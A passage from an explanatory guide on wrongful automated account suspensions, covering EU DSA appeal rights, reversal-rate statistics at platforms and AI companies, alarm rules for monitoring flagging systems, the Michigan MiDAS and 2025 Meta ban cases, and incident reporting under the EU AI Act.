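- the facts behind the decision and, where relevant, whether it followed a report or the platform's own checks;
- any use of software to find the post or make the decision;
- the law or the platform rule that the post allegedly broke, and why;
- how she can contest the decision.

The coach most needs to know which post was flagged and which rule the platform thinks it broke. She can then send the fixture list and explain that Dijon is a fencing team. Without that information, she might use her complaint to defend the wrong post, such as a photograph of a sabre.

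Some operators give much less information. On 18 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine payments company. In an email quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic cited "a high volume of signals" and claimed that staff had checked them, but named no rule or conversation. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that more than 15 hours after his post went viral, he announced that Anthropic had restored the accounts after an apparent false positive. The DSA protects only users in the EU, but such an email would fall well short of Article 17.

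The Act doesn't require a statement if the platform has no contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial material, such as spam. As a result, a user whom software wrongly identifies as a spammer also loses her right to an explanation. In a similar mistake, Google's automated protection wrongly locked a developer's account on suspicion that a bot had created it, which Google admitted in late November 2026, according to The Geek's *Google признала ошибочную блокировку аккаунтов. Теперь компания меняет правила*.

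### The complaint to the platform

Under Article 20, the coach has at least six months to complain online, free of charge. The platform must handle her complaint in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, though the article sets no deadline in days. If she shows that the post broke no rule, the platform must reverse the suspension without undue delay. Either way, it must send her a reasoned decision and tell her about outside dispute bodies.

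Article 20(6) also requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Software can sort the complaints, find the relevant posts and suggest an answer, but the article doesn't specify how much a person has to do. A platform would probably break the rule if it had one employee "supervise" thousands of automatic refusals an hour, for much the same reason that adding a token reviewer doesn't take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

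Users often suspect that nobody has read their appeal. In November 2026 one ChatGPT subscriber claimed that OpenAI had automatically rejected two of his appeals, one within a few minutes and the other in about a minute, according to *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI had not explained the complaints or published a count, and nobody has verified them. A very fast refusal doesn't prove that software acted alone, but a person who spent a minute on an appeal can't have read much of the account.

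Proper human review of every complaint would take many people. TikTok reported about 15.4 million complaints in the EU in the second half of 2025. Spending two minutes on each would take about 710 reviewers, each working 120 hours a month, and spending twelve minutes would take about 4,300. A platform with that workload will be tempted to let the software decide and have people approve its decisions in bulk.

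Meta's users describe similar problems. The company's Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on its first case about a banned account. According to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, many commenters said they could not appeal or never got an explanation. These comments came from people with a reason to complain, so they don't show how common the problems are. The Board suggested that Meta should let users explain themselves in writing and tell them when AI has helped to penalise their account. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board found that the ban in this case was correct because the user had made severe threats against a journalist.

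### The outside dispute body

If the platform rejects the coach's complaint, Article 21 lets her choose any certified dispute body that handles her kind of case. She pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform usually covers the cost. The body should normally decide within 90 days. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform must engage in good faith. She can also go to court at any stage.

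Few users pursue out-of-court disputes. The largest platforms reported 14,989 in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome, according to Maynard's tally of their reports, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

The best evidence on suspended accounts comes from the *Transparency Report* of Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. From April 2025 to March 2026, it received more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions. More than 5,000 were in scope, meaning that they contained enough information and concerned a subject it covers, which excludes hacked accounts, for example. It reviewed the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 cases, and overturned 35% of those suspensions.

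An independent person reviewed the evidence in fewer than 3% of the in-scope disputes. In most of the others, the platform did not send the evidence. The Appeals Centre asks for the last piece of content that allegedly broke the rules, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may make a default decision in the user's favour, which is purely procedural. The coach would have won, but nobody outside the platform would have read her post, and the platform could leave her account suspended.

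The Appeals Centre gives several reasons for the missing evidence. Some platforms claim they can't locate the content, even when the user has supplied all the details the platforms agreed were necessary. Others send something of little use, such as the short description on the user's profile. Some argue, wrongly in the Appeals Centre's view, that suspensions for repeatedly sharing bad content fall outside Article 21. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 in-scope disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions.

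Part of the problem may be what the dispute body requests. Most of the suspensions in scope were for breaking "account policies". If a platform suspends someone because her device matches a banned user's, no single post explains the decision, so the dispute body needs the matching data. But a platform that has lost the evidence can hardly have reviewed the user's internal complaint properly.

We can't tell from the 35% how many of the other suspensions were wrong. The platforms controlled which evidence arrived, and they may have found evidence more easily, or sent it more willingly, when they had a strong case.

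Default decisions also distort the totals for all kinds of dispute. The Appeals Centre made 10,285 decisions, 7,378 of them defaults. It overturned 59% of platform decisions when it reviewed the content, but the figure rises to 88% if we count defaults as losses for the platforms. Maynard's figure of 85.5% for out-of-court decisions against the largest platforms in late 2025 probably includes many defaults too.

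A user who wins a dispute may still not get the account back. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the results of five dispute bodies. One of them, User Rights in Berlin, measured how often platforms ended up handling the content as it had recommended. The rate was near 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the growth of dispute settlement.

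User Rights also has a cheaper way to settle disputes. It passes on the user's explanation at the start and invites the platform to reconsider. Platforms corrected themselves at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, ranging from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. The coach's explanation about Dijon might well be enough. If a platform reverses a decision as soon as an outsider forwards the user's explanation, it should check whether anyone read that explanation the first time.

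### How often operators reverse themselves

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Act began to apply, and that platforms have reversed almost 50 million of them (30%). Maynard's tally for the second half of 2025 gives a higher rate of 39.1%. In that period, the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints for which they published an outcome.

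These figures don't show that platforms got worse, because the Commission's figure covers two years, Maynard's covers six months, and they may not include the same services. Both figures combine contested posts with suspended accounts, so neither gives a reversal rate for suspensions alone. Maynard also had to leave out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which published no outcomes.

Reversal rates vary widely by service. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints, YouTube in 9.6%, and the online shop SHEIN in 93.5%. Some reversals at shops may not involve mistakes. If a seller wins by sending a missing safety certificate, for example, the shop may have been right to remove the product at first.

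Anthropic publishes the clearest counts of any AI company. The 2024 figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). No AI Lockout, a campaign website, relays the appeals and reversals for late 2025. The percentages are calculated from the rounded counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals reversed | Share of bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
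| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the six months before. Roughly 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. The counts don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts or its reviewers became more willing to admit them. Some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

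OpenAI gives no total for bans, appeals or reversals on its main transparency page. Its EU complaint figures are in spreadsheets that accompany the cover letter. The suspension counts in those spreadsheets include some warnings.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

An error rate is the share of all suspensions that were wrong. A reversal rate is the share of appeals that succeeded, so it also depends on who appeals and who decides. Suppose two operators each ban 10,000 accounts:

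| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong bans | 100 | 2,000 |
| Appeals from wrongly banned users | 60 | 120 |
| Appeals from rightly banned users | 140 | 80 |
| Successful appeals, all from wrongly banned users | 60 | 60 |
| **Reversal rate** | **30%** | **30%** |
| **Error rate** | **1%** | **20%** |
| Wrongly banned users still locked out | 40 | 1,940 |

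Operator A makes few mistakes, explains its bans, and corrects every mistake that a user appeals. Operator B makes twenty times as many mistakes. It hides the appeal form, so most wrongly banned users give up, and its hurried reviewers reject half of the valid appeals they get. Someone who saw only the reversal rates would think the two operators were equally reliable.

People are more likely to appeal if they need the account, know how to complain and think they might win. A coach who sells lessons through her account will probably appeal. Someone who used an account twice a year may not bother, and a spammer with a thousand accounts may open another. A high reversal rate can therefore come from a clear notice that helps people with strong cases to appeal and persuades others not to.

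A user may not appeal if she never received the notice, can't write in a language the form accepts, has already found another service, or fears a penalty. Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to suspend the processing of complaints, after a warning, from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. In late 2025 the largest platforms reported about 1.65 million such suspensions, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. Many may have been justified, but a user who has lost one fair complaint may hesitate to make another.

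**Who decides.** The operator's own staff usually decide the first appeal. If they all treat any use of "slaughter" in a post as a threat, they will reject the coach's complaint, and the reversal rate will fall even though the operator has made a second mistake.

Reversals set a rough minimum for the number of errors, as long as the reviewers were right to grant them. By that measure, Anthropic probably made at least 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026. If the users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the true number would be around 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because many of the banned accounts may have belonged to people who knew why they lost them. Neither number can replace a fresh review of a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

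### When an operator can't explain everything

If a bank has reported the student with eleven incoming transfers, the ban on tipping off still lets staff tell her that a payment is delayed and explain how to complain. They should use the same neutral wording for every delayed payment, because people would soon learn the meaning of any phrase reserved for reported customers.

The student may therefore need someone independent to review evidence that she can't see. If her bank is British and rejects her complaint, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can receive information from the bank in confidence. If she accepts the ombudsman's final decision, it binds the bank, which gives her a stronger remedy than the coach has under Article 21.

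For contracts made since 28 April 2026, British banks must generally give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing an account, but there are exceptions, including for suspected serious crime.

The police may want a platform to keep quiet during an investigation. Article 17 has no general exception for this, but it also doesn't require the statement of reasons to mention a referral to the police. A platform can therefore usually tell a user which messages broke which rule without disclosing the referral. If the police want even the suspension kept secret, the platform needs a legal basis for not notifying the user or has to delay the suspension.

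Operators worry that detailed reasons for a flag will teach abusers how to avoid detection. A notice can usually name the post and the rule without revealing the classifier's score, the threshold or the words that triggered it. Operators may also have to hide who reported the user. If a woman reports her former partner's threats, a notice that quotes a private message only she received could identify her to him.

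### A fresh reviewer, a deadline and interim access

Article 20 doesn't require a different reviewer for the appeal, but an operator should provide one, because the person who suspended the coach would have to admit her own mistake to lift the suspension. The new reviewer should read the coach's explanation and the post in context, and record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's. At Belo, Anthropic's staff had supposedly confirmed the software's findings before the ban, so another quick look at the same signals might only have repeated the error.

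The operator should also set a deadline for deciding appeals and publish how often it meets that deadline. Two working days would be reasonable when someone's income depends on the account, and two weeks in most other cases. The two-week deadline would match the Platform Work Directive's limit for replies to workers. If the operator misses the deadline in a low-risk case, it could restore the account until someone makes a decision. If the case involves a credible threat of violence, the operator should keep the account restricted and send the late appeal to a more senior person.

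An operator should check whether publicity gets people a faster review. Both Belo and the Google user regained access after their complaints spread on X. The coach, who has fewer followers than a technology executive, shouldn't need a viral post to get her account back.

While the appeal is pending, the operator can often limit the harm to the user. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* page, banned users can still log in to appeal, export their data or delete their account, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on what they did. That exception is sensible because someone who asked for help with a weapon shouldn't be able to download the answers. The coach's platform could let her message existing customers but not post in public. A bank could hold the disputed transfers and let the student use the rest of her balance for rent, if the law allows it.

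Some mistaken locks need little investigation. After the mistake in November, Google announced that from 1 December more users could unlock their own accounts by confirming a phone number. That may work when the only question is whether a real person owns the account. It would not help the coach, because the platform already knows who she is and has misunderstood what she meant.

### Putting the records right

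When the coach wins her appeal, the platform should restore her posts, followers and customer messages as well as her login. It should pay any earnings it withheld and remove the strike against her, so that her next mistake doesn't count as a second offence. Appeals Centre Europe recommended that TikTok restore a Romanian user's content and remove the strike, and TikTok later confirmed that it had done so. The dispute had begun in March 2025, but the content didn't reach the Appeals Centre until May.

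Paid services may also have to fix the user's subscription. When OpenAI wrongly suspended some users on 5 June 2026, it restored their access and had to fix their subscriptions and credits, according to the timeline in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) records that OpenAI emailed the affected users about their accounts. An operator could also extend a subscription by the number of days lost, without waiting for the user to ask.

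The suspension may have had effects elsewhere in the platform's systems. If the platform put the coach's phone number and device on a blocklist to stop her opening a new account, it should remove them, or the software may suspend her again. It should also check any accounts it suspended only because they were linked to hers, such as her husband's. The engineers should correct the label on her case so that the next version of the classifier isn't trained to treat her post as a real threat.

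Wrong information can also spread to other organisations. In Britain, many banks share fraud warnings through a database run by Cifas, a fraud-prevention body, and a warning can stay there for up to six years. If a bank clears the student but leaves its warning in the database, other banks may refuse to open an account for her, and she may not know why. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must generally tell everyone it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

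If the operator has already reported the user to the police, it should send a correction to the same officer or office, under the same case number. The correction should explain what the operator got wrong and which parts of the original report are still accurate. The police may keep the original report, but an officer who later looks up the user should be able to see the correction as well.

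## Noticing and containing a failure of the flagging system

An appeal can correct one wrong decision, but if the software is making the same mistake on thousands of accounts, the operator has to find the underlying fault. That can be difficult because a flagging system that has gone wrong usually keeps running, producing scores and filling the queue.

### Six kinds of failure

The times in this table are rough estimates, and they depend heavily on whether anyone is looking.

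| Failure | What reveals it | How long it can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of wrongful flags | A jump in flags, then a jump in appeals | Hours if someone watches the daily count; months if the operator waits for appeals |
| A silent fall in recall | Missed test cases, real cases in samples of unflagged accounts, reports from victims or journalists | Months or years |
| Unequal error rates between groups | Error rates for each language, age group or nationality | Indefinitely, if nobody breaks down the figures |
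| An outage or backlog | Flags stop arriving, or the oldest unopened flag keeps getting older | Minutes for an outage; weeks for a backlog |
| A leak of case data | Unusual downloads in the access log, or case details turning up elsewhere | Months, often until an outsider finds the data |
| Misconduct by a reviewer | Visits to accounts that had no flag, or decisions that second reviewers keep reversing | Years, if nobody checks the access log |

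A burst of wrongful flags is the easiest failure to notice because the people it harms complain. A fall in recall can look like good news, since the queue gets shorter and fewer users appeal. Outsiders are often the first to notice the problem. According to the software-written summary in OECD's *Instagram's AI Fails to Block Child Abuse Ads in India* (2026), a BBC investigation revealed that Instagram had approved paid advertisements for child abuse material. In Michigan, an audit found that the state had overpaid more than $6 billion in unemployment benefits after March 2020 on claims it should have flagged for review, according to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023).

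Backlogs also harm innocent people. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that the state's unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and had not made payments related to nearly 80% of them. A Calgary DJ told CTV News that Instagram had promised to answer his appeal in one or two days, but he was still waiting after about 130. An operator that tracks only the average time for finished appeals would miss his case, because the average excludes appeals that are still open.

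### What to monitor

The number of flags is the quickest signal of a failure. The operator should count flags separately for each detector, rule, country and software version, because a surge in one of them may not show in the total. Reversals on appeal come later and depend on who appeals, but they can show that flags are wrong and not just numerous.

To catch a fall in recall, the operator can run a fixed set of dangerous and harmless test conversations through the software every night. If the software hasn't changed, its answers shouldn't change much, so even a small drop is worth investigating. A fixed set won't reveal a new kind of threat, so the operator also needs random samples of real accounts, both flagged and unflagged.

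Error rates by group can reveal failures that hardly affect the overall figures. Suppose 100,000 of the AI company's 10 million users write mainly in Hungarian. At the usual false-positive rate of 0.1%, the system would wrongly flag about 100 of them a month. If an update raises that to 160, the company's monthly total of false flags rises by only 0.6%, too little to notice. Among Hungarian speakers, the count would normally vary by chance by about 10 either way, so an extra 60 is very unlikely to be luck.

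### An alarm rule with numbers

The AI company gets 10,090 flags a month, or about 336 a day. Suppose its records show a standard deviation of 40, meaning that the daily count typically differs from the average by about that much. A common rule sounds an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above average:

336 + (3 × 40) = 456

If nothing is wrong and the counts follow a bell curve, a day has about a 0.135% chance of having more than 456 flags, so the company would get a false alarm roughly once every two years. It should also have an alarm for days with fewer than 216 flags, in case part of the system has stopped. The two alarms together would give about one false alarm a year. If the company used both on each of ten detectors, it would get about ten false alarms a year, which is still manageable.

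The company has to measure the variation rather than assume it. If flags arrived independently, the standard deviation would be only about 18, the square root of 336, and the upper limit would be 391. Real flags tend to come in clusters, for example after a shooting in the news. If the true standard deviation is 40, a limit of 391 would produce a false alarm about every 12 days, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

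An update that doubled the number of wrong flags would push the count to about 670 and set off the alarm on the first day. A smaller fault could last much longer. If wrong flags rose by 15%, the average would be 386 a day, and the count would have only about a 4% chance of passing 456 on any given day, so the alarm would take 25 days on average to go off. Weekly averages vary less, by about 15, so the company could add an alarm for any week that averages more than 381 flags a day. That alarm would have about a 60% chance of going off after the first full week.

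Neither alarm would detect a fall in recall. If the system suddenly missed half the dangerous accounts it used to catch, the daily count would drop by one or two.

### What to do when something is wrong

Suppose a ride-hailing app installs a new map on Friday evening. The map doesn't show that a bridge is closed, so the software treats the detour as fare-padding. By Sunday afternoon it has suspended 340 drivers, against about 20 on a normal weekend, and an alarm sounds. The company should respond in this order:

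1. Declare the failure. Anyone on duty should be able to do this before they know the cause. A mistaken declaration wastes a few hours, but waiting for a manager until Monday would cost the drivers another evening's fares. The company should write down the time, because legal deadlines for reporting may depend on it.
2. Name a lead. One person takes charge and has the authority to stop the system without asking the team that built it.
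3. Stop automatic suspensions or go back to Friday's map. Flags can still go to reviewers in the meantime.
4. Preserve the logs. Engineers save the faulty map, the scores and the software version, and switch off any automatic deletion. If they can copy these in a few minutes, they should do it before restoring the old version, which might overwrite them.
5. Find every affected account. The company searches for all drivers flagged with the new map, including those who never appealed. Some may have received only a warning or fewer trips.
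6. Restore and compensate. It lifts the suspensions, removes the strikes and pays each driver what he normally earns on a weekend, without making him apply. About 20 of the 340 may really have been cheating, so reviewers still have to look at the individual cases. They can do that after the drivers are back at work.
7. Find the cause. The missing bridge closure is only part of it. The company also needs to know why nobody tested the map on recent trips, and why the software could suspend 340 people without anyone's approval.
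8. Confirm the fix. Engineers run the corrected system on the weekend's trips. It should clear the drivers who took the detour and still flag known cheats. For the next few weeks, they check that it doesn't suspend the restored drivers again.

### Pausing the system or leaving it on

Stopping a faulty system protects people it would wrongly flag, but some real dangers will then go unnoticed. The AI company catches about three dangerous users a day, so it would miss about six if it switched off detection for two days. It could run the stored conversations through the repaired system afterwards, but that would be too late if one of the six attacked someone on the first night.

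If an update doubles the number of wrong flags, the company can stop automatic bans and keep sending flags to reviewers. The extra 333 flags a day would take about 67 hours to review, or the work of 11 more people. The company might manage that for a few days by borrowing staff from less urgent queues. Going back to the earlier version is usually better if that version worked, although the company loses whatever the update had improved.

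A bank has less time, because thieves can empty accounts within minutes if it stops blocking suspicious card payments. It could keep automatic blocks for the highest scores and text other customers to confirm their payments.

A benefits agency looking for old overpayments loses almost nothing by pausing, because the money has already been paid out and a claimant who owes $2,000 will still owe it next month. The agency should therefore stop that system's automatic decisions at the first serious sign of trouble. Michigan's unemployment agency let its automatic decisions continue for more than a year after judges began pointing out the faults.

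### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find claimants who had collected benefits by fraud. The software compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes what happened next.

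Employers often reported wages for a whole quarter without saying which weeks the person had worked. In those cases MiDAS spread the wages evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other seven. MiDAS would assign her $300 in wages for each week, so she would appear to have hidden $2,100 while on benefits.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she thought she was entitled to benefits, with a list of possible answers. If she chose "I needed the money", the software found her guilty of fraud, even if she had denied any intent. It did the same if she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched claims up to six years old and kept sending letters to addresses even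 after the post office had returned earlier ones.

The agency could charge a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and could seize tax refunds and wages. It sent notices to an address Kristen Mendyk had left, then charged her more than $32,000, including about $9,400 for the alleged overpayment. She later conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake.

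The agency's consultants had advised it to have an examiner review the software's recommendations, but it let the software decide alone, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. When staff did take part, they used the same decision rules as the software. It could be hard to tell whether a person or the software had decided. An agency witness said an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the log marked them "batch", the label for automatic steps. Several steps had happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

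Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped automatic fraud decisions that August. It then reviewed the old cases. An early review of 22,427 computer-made findings, described in a Guardian report copied in the AI Incident Database, produced the widely quoted error rate of 93%. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed:

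| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most reversed cases, according to the agency, claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. They should have faced a demand for repayment but no fraud penalty.

We can't conclude that investigators halved the error rate, because they may have received different kinds of cases. They could also repeat the software's errors by following its rules. When the agency was about halfway through reviewing the investigators' cases, 72% of the reversals came from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Another 15% came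 from asking the claimant for more information. The share of findings made by software alone is also uncertain. It was 64% in the table, but the court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of all fraud findings in the period may have been automatic. The two counts probably define "automatic" differently.

The agency refunded $20.8 million. A class action led to a separate $20 million settlement, but it covered only people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). Class members waited nearly nine years for the money (University of Michigan, 2024). Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

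The agency would have caught the failure if it had tracked what happened to its fraud findings on appeal. State auditors found that judges upheld only 8% of them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Judges had also identified part of the cause. In April 2014, one blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS for a finding against a landscaping worker who had correctly reported quitting his job, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. In other decisions, judges explained that MiDAS could not read some scanned documents. The agency let the software keep deciding cases for 15 months after the April 2014 decision.

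A simple rule would have been to pause automatic findings if judges upheld fewer than 25 in any batch of 50. If judges normally upheld 70%, a batch would trigger the rule by chance only about once in a thousand times. At MiDAS's rate of 8%, they would have upheld about four. The limit needs to be fixed rather than based on the agency's other cases, because judges upheld only 21% of its decisions in cases that didn't involve fraud, and 8% might have looked only moderately bad by comparison.

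Appeals were slow, and the backlog passed 26,000 cases in April 2015. The agency could have learned of the errors sooner by checking 50 random findings in the first month and telephoning the claimants. At an error rate of 85%, about 42 would have been wrong. The reviewers would have had to use their own judgement rather than the software's rules.

### The 2025 suspensions at Meta

In 2025, people in many countries complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Instagram and Facebook accounts. Meta had accused many of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 36,000 people signed a petition, and over 500 contacted the BBC, according to its article *Angry, confused and worried about police*. They claimed that Meta's AI was banning innocent people and handling their appeals. Meta did not comment on those claims.

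The number of complaints doesn't prove that a system has failed. Meta's platforms have more than 3 billion users, so even 50,000 wrongful bans would affect fewer than two in every 100,000. Ordinary mistakes could produce that many over several months. The timing in South Korea is better evidence. Most users there reported a sharp increase in suspensions between 3 and 4 June, according to Asia Business Daily, which suggests that Meta changed something or that something broke.

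Meta admitted different things in different places. It told Social Media Today that it had fixed a "technical error" affecting some Facebook Groups, and some group administrators heard that their groups would be restored within 48 hours. The BBC reported that Meta denied any wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. But *Meta faces backlash in South Korea over mysterious account bans* (Moon, 2025) reports that Meta's South Korean office acknowledged a technical error while people were still locked out of their accounts. MLex reports that Meta also admitted its AI moderation tools might have over-enforced the rules there.

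Meta has not published the number of wrongful bans or explained their cause. In February 2026, South Korea's media regulator opened a formal investigation into the suspensions of May and June 2025. According to Digital Today, the regulator said that Meta had stepped up monitoring under its youth protection policies since 2024, and that many permanently suspended accounts had nothing to do with youth protection. Stricter child-safety enforcement is therefore a plausible cause, but nobody outside Meta has confirmed it.

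Some people recovered their accounts through the ordinary appeal process, and others only after a journalist intervened. A 21-year-old woman in Texas, whom the BBC calls Lucia, was suspended from Instagram for more than two weeks. She suspected the software had misjudged a picture of her and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Instagram restored her account without explanation about seven hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about it.

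A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. Instagram restored the account and apologised at the end of July. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He regained his Facebook account two days later, but was still locked out of Instagram when the BBC published its article. He told the BBC he was worried that the police would come to his door.

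A daily count of bans under each rule in each country would probably have revealed the jump in South Korea by 4 June. A few thousand extra bans could easily go unnoticed in a total for all of Meta's platforms. Specialists could then have reviewed a random sample of 100 new bans under the affected rule, without seeing earlier verdicts such as the one that upheld Ryan's ban. Going by Meta's own figures for posts, about one removal in ten is a mistake. If bans for child exploitation were normally no worse, at most about ten of the 100 would be wrong, and finding 30 would be a strong reason to stop automatic bans under that rule.

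Meta could also count how many restored accounts it bans again within a week. That number should be close to zero. In another case reported by the BBC, Meta suspended a Dutch shop owner's personal account again five minutes after restoring it. When that happens to more than a handful of people, the operator has reversed its decisions without fixing what caused them.

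## Reporting system failures to regulators, customers and the public

An operator whose flagging system has failed may have to report the failure to several authorities, each with its own deadline, or to none. This depends more on the operator's line of business than on how many people the failure harmed.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in each EU country where it happened. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

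- (a) someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as examples of incidents or malfunctions. A burst of wrongful flags, an unnoticed fall in recall and an outage would all count. The provider has to report them only if they lead to one of the four harms. For wrongful flags, the relevant harm will usually be the one in point (c).

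Under the draft, a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it, even if a human decision came in between. In one of the draft's examples, software wrongly flags a person as unreliable and a lender then refuses her a loan. An operator therefore can't escape the duty to report just because a reviewer confirmed the flag. The draft excludes harm that results from unexpected errors by the people using the system, and an operator might claim that its reviewer made one. That would be hard to argue if the reviewer simply trusted the software, because under the Act, providers should expect automation bias.

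A missed case can also be a reportable incident, such as when software classifies a patient as low risk and the doctor overlooks an illness that would otherwise have been easy to spot. The same reasoning would apply to an attacker whom a flagging system missed, except that systems that look for violent users are usually not classed as high-risk.

The draft reads point (c) narrowly. Providers would have to report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", meaning rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The Commission's reason is that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action.

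The draft sets a higher threshold for reporting than the Act. Legislators put "serious" in the other three points and left it out of this one, possibly on purpose. The draft also gives no number for "large scale", and its example of indirect harm involves one person's loan. If a benefits agency's software wrongly cut off a single family's benefits and they lost their home, the agency would probably not have to report it under the draft, although a court could read the Act differently.

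Others object to the wording for different reasons. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has broadly criticised vague or undefined terms, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* asks how different people could apply the "serious" threshold in the same way. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system and one cause. They point to pricing software at German petrol stations, where competing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement.

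Account flagging can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a bank wrongly marks the student with the eleven transfers as a money launderer and enters a warning in a shared database. Software at four other banks reads the warning and closes her accounts. It isn't obvious who should report the harm, because the four systems worked as intended and the first bank may never hear about the closures.

### Deadlines, first reports and changes to the system

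The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that it reasonably likely did. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident:

| Type of incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
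| Widespread infringement | 2 days |

A "widespread infringement" breaks EU law that protects individuals and harms their collective interests across borders. It can affect people in at least two EU countries other than the one where it began or where the company is based, or consist of the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three countries at once. Under the draft, the event must also be a serious incident, so the two-day reporting deadline would not apply to a minor fault, even if it occurred in ten countries.

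The Act lets the provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later, because two days is rarely enough to find the cause of a software failure. The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

However, the provider must tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission interprets such alterations broadly, to include software updates, configuration changes, edits to log files and switching off monitoring tools.

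Keeping the system unaltered can conflict with the need to stop the harm. The ride-hailing company that suspended 340 drivers because of a faulty map would want to restore Friday's map at once, which is a configuration change. The Act forbids altering the system as part of an investigation, which arguably still allows emergency repairs, but the draft is less clear. The safest course is to copy the faulty version and its logs, send the authority a short email, and then restore the old map. The Act requires the company to inform the authority but not to wait for its permission, so these steps need only delay the repair by minutes.

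A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor, and the authorities. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. A gig-work platform that bought its software from a small vendor abroad should therefore have its own report ready.

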